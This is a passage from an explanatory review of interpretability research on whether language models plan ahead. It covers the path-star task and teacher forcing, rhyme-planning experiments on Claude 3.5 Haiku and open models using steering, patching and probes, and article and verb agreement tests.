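During training, however, the model is always given the correct tokens before the one it has to predict, which researchers call teacher forcing. Once it has the 9, it can find the 4 by looking up the link that starts with 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The model learns the lookup quickly, and from then on it can learn more about the task only from the choice between 9 and 7. That choice is hard to learn because the answer is right only if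 every backward step is right. If there are c possible operations at each of l steps, the model has to find one combination among cˡ.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba models on 200,000 such graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of paths, which is no better than guessing the first step at random. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not the path led to the goal.

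Changing what the model has to predict can solve the problem. Even models trained from scratch learned the task when the target was the path in reverse, from goal to start. Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct answer during training, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. In most cases, the models couldn't fit even the training data. The method worked on some of the easier graphs, and in the case they examined closely, the model learned the later nodes first. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats this inconsistent success as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) compared several objectives on the same kind of graph. It favours one that doesn't commit the model to a left-to-right order, arguing that looking both ahead and back along a sequence encourages planning.

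These results are compatible with those from Wu and colleagues' artificial task. Training rewards preparation in that task because later predictions stay poor without it, whereas later predictions in the path task are easy without preparation. Rhyming verse may be closer to the path task, because a model in training has already seen "His hunger was like a starving" when it has to predict "rabbit". Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but have not tested, that stories have the same problem. A model may learn to deduce how a plot resolves from the backstory it has just read, without learning to choose a backstory that allows a good resolution.

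### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line restricts the last word of the second long before the model has to write it. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for "rabbit", which a model had written to rhyme with "grab it". The graph led back to the line break, before the second line had begun, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

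Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led the model to write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In the original line, the features had also promoted "like", which sets up the comparison. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for unrelated words. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they injected the feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

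The injections show that the model can write towards a word that researchers supply. The suppression experiment is better evidence that it also writes towards candidate words it has produced itself. Lindsey and colleagues found such candidates in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed the rest or because the model doesn't always plan. Improvisation is a poor explanation for the poems where they did find candidates. However, those poems all come from one model whose weights are not public, so other researchers turned to open models.

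### Steering 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over many first lines ending in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and over many ending in another, such as "-ight". Then they multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token of a new poem.

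Steering the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. This alone doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation, because it would also change the rhyme in a model that computed it only at the end of the second line. The second line's earlier words are better evidence. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

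To measure this, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line, so only the wording of the second could indicate the rhyme. All the models chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line came from a steered model, they chose the new rhyme about as often as they had chosen the original rhyme for lines written without steering. Topic could account for some of this, since a line about an injury suggests "pain" even when nothing has to rhyme.

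Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models, though weaker in the smaller ones. But steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, they traced much of the effect to two attention heads. In four examples, copying these heads' outputs from a steered run into an ordinary run reproduced 59% to 93% of the shift between two continuations. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually influenced word choice only towards the end of the second line.

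### New words that don't lead to the new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. They require both forward planning, in which an early representation causes the model to write a particular word later, and backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write words that make that later word fit. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

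Judging by their circuits, the larger models seemed to do little to prepare the rhyme when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought in features for the sound to match. When the researchers strengthened these end-of-line features earlier in the line, the models rhymed too early.

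Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the original rhyme's sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. With this steering, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Their second lines also departed from the original wording earlier than unsteered lines that differed from it only through random sampling. In the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering changed the wording no more than random sampling did.

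But the new wording was no better suited to the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from each line and had the model complete the line while they kept steering it towards the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after the steered and original wordings. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report forward planning but no strong evidence of backward planning, though the results for the two largest models slightly supported it.

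They did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening features like this one while a model continued a children's story sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, though, only about 10% of the outputs included the feature's word, made sense and adapted the wording leading up to it.

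### One model that relies on the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probing with patching in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break and at later positions. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear difference between the two positions, but Gemma-3 models of every size did.

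The patching experiments used pairs of poems whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". The researchers copied activations from one poem into the other and counted how often the second line ended in the copied rhyme. When they patched the last word of the first line at every layer, the largest models of all three families switched rhymes 75% to 85% of the time. When they patched the line break, Gemma-3-27B switched 67% of the time, and none of the other 13 models did so more than 7% of the time. Most of the models therefore hardly used the rhyme information that a probe could decode at the line break. Researchers have also found with other probes that models may not use the information a probe can decode.

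Patching one layer at a time showed where Gemma-3-27B starts to use the line break. In the early layers, only patching the last word affected the rhyme. Around layer 30 that effect fell sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at layer 33, where it switched the rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui traced this shift to attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching any one head had no measurable effect. Patching five together, and letting through only the information that came from the last word, switched the rhyme 57% of the time, or about 90% of the peak effect. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

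The experiments used only five pairs of poems, so the percentages are imprecise. A separate steering test with more data showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui's patching shows that Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it later. However, they measured only the rhyme, so the patching does not show that the stored rhyme shapes the words in between.

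### Small models and the next word

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Strengthening a word's features at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line still ended with the poem's original rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out".

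In these tests, an increase in rhyming lines could be mistaken for weak evidence of planning, because some of the lines merely repeated the injected word. The number of lines ending in the same rhyme family as "around" rose from 21 to 38, but among lines that didn't contain the injected word, it fell from 17 to zero.

Jacopin chose the features by the words they promote, and features chosen this way might miss a more abstract plan. A further test on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by patching whole activations. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin replaced the activations at the following line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The model then ended its line in the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch. The difference was not statistically significant,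 and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the two line breaks did differ, so they carried some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger. The failure also applies only to the line break. Gemma 2 2B rhymed with the original word in about 30% of lines, with or without the patch, so it must have been getting the rhyme from somewhere other than the line break, most likely the word itself.

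### Where the rhyme studies disagree

| Study | Models | Intervention | Effect on the rhyme | Preparation in the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for whole words, at the line break | Injected word ends the line in 70% of cases | Present in published examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Average difference between two rhymes | Changes in all models at the last word, but clearly in only two at the line break | Above chance in all models |
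| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Features for sounds, at the end of the first line | Changes up to about 40% of the time in the two largest | Wording changes in the two largest, but doesn't suit the new rhyme better |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Whole activations, at the last word or line break | Changes in most models at the last word, but only in Gemma-3-27B at the line break | Not measured |
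| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Whole activations, at the line break | No detectable change | Not measured |

Part of the apparent conflict is about where in the text models plan the rhyme. Maar and colleagues agree with Ma and Rui that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break and that the Qwen3 and Llama models they tested do not. Jacopin's result for a small Gemma model fits this pattern. None of these results shows that a model has no plan, because a model could retrieve the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line at any point in the second line and still choose its words to suit that rhyme.

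Neither size nor tokenization alone explains which models use the line break. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't rely on it, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B responds strongly to steering there. Qwen and Llama combine the comma and the line break into one token, whereas Gemma keeps them separate. The smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate but show no handoff.

Maar and colleagues disagree more substantially with Hanna and Ameisen, since both groups tested Qwen3 models and reached different conclusions about backward planning. The groups used different standards. Maar and colleagues ask whether the second line points to the right rhyme more often than chance, and a short phrase such as "in a golden" before "light" can be enough. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether steering produces wording that suits the new rhyme better than the old wording did. The features Hanna and Ameisen used also captured only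 some of each model's information about rhyme, so a weaker effect is unsurprising. Both sets of results would make sense if these models prepare mainly for the last few words of a line.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the best example of a model that plans a whole line. But the evidence comes from a small number of poems, and the published examples show how the planning works but not how often it happens. A late search for a rhyme is easier to reconcile with the word-statistics account than a line shaped from the start by a word that has not yet appeared.

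### Articles, verbs and animals

Grammar provides simpler cases, because the form of one word can depend on the next. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to identify the profession before it can choose the article. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

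In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Turning such features off made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen "a" by mistake. Their influence passed partly through features for choosing an article, as one would expect if the model was choosing the article to fit the upcoming noun. They didn't work mainly by promoting "an" directly, because when the researchers prevented them from affecting other features, strengthening them did harm as often as good.

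In a similar task with five dogs, four of which went away, small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result didn't affect their choice of verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters correctly wrote "is". Tests on the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were less successful, and the researchers found few planning features for them. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the common ones.

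Maar and colleagues report that steering affects the choice between "a" and "an" in models as small as one billion parameters. They steered 23 models at the question mark towards a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye", and the proportion of "a" to "an" shifted accordingly in all of them. The two findings are compatible, because steering can shift the proportion even in a model that seldom chooses the right article unaided. In a small further experiment, Gemma 3 27B also adjusted a verb to agree with an answer that came several tokens later.

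Claims that models plan further ahead often rely on probes. In a 2025 study, Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict features of a model's answer from its activations at the end of the prompt, and took the probes' success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of their tests, in which a model continues a story by introducing a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, at predicting which of four common animals would appear. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from another story, the model switched to that story's animal less than 10% of the time. The earlier tokens of the prompt were still in place, so the model may have drawn on them instead.

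The wording before the animal gave no sign of planning either, since many animals other than a fox could have followed "small, curious". Hanna and Ameisen also point out that a probe could predict far ahead in a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although such counting requires no plan.

There is even less evidence of distant planning in ordinary prose. On a varied collection of text, Ma and Rui's probes became less accurate with each additional token of distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequency. The probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average. A linear probe could miss a plan stored in another format, but the contrast suggests that these models represent a distant word mainly when the text strongly constrains it.

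Training may also affect how much a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen note that teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so failing to plan adds little to the loss on later tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which could make planning more useful. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had higher planning scores than their base models. The instruction-tuned models also rhymed more reliably, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra training taught them to plan.
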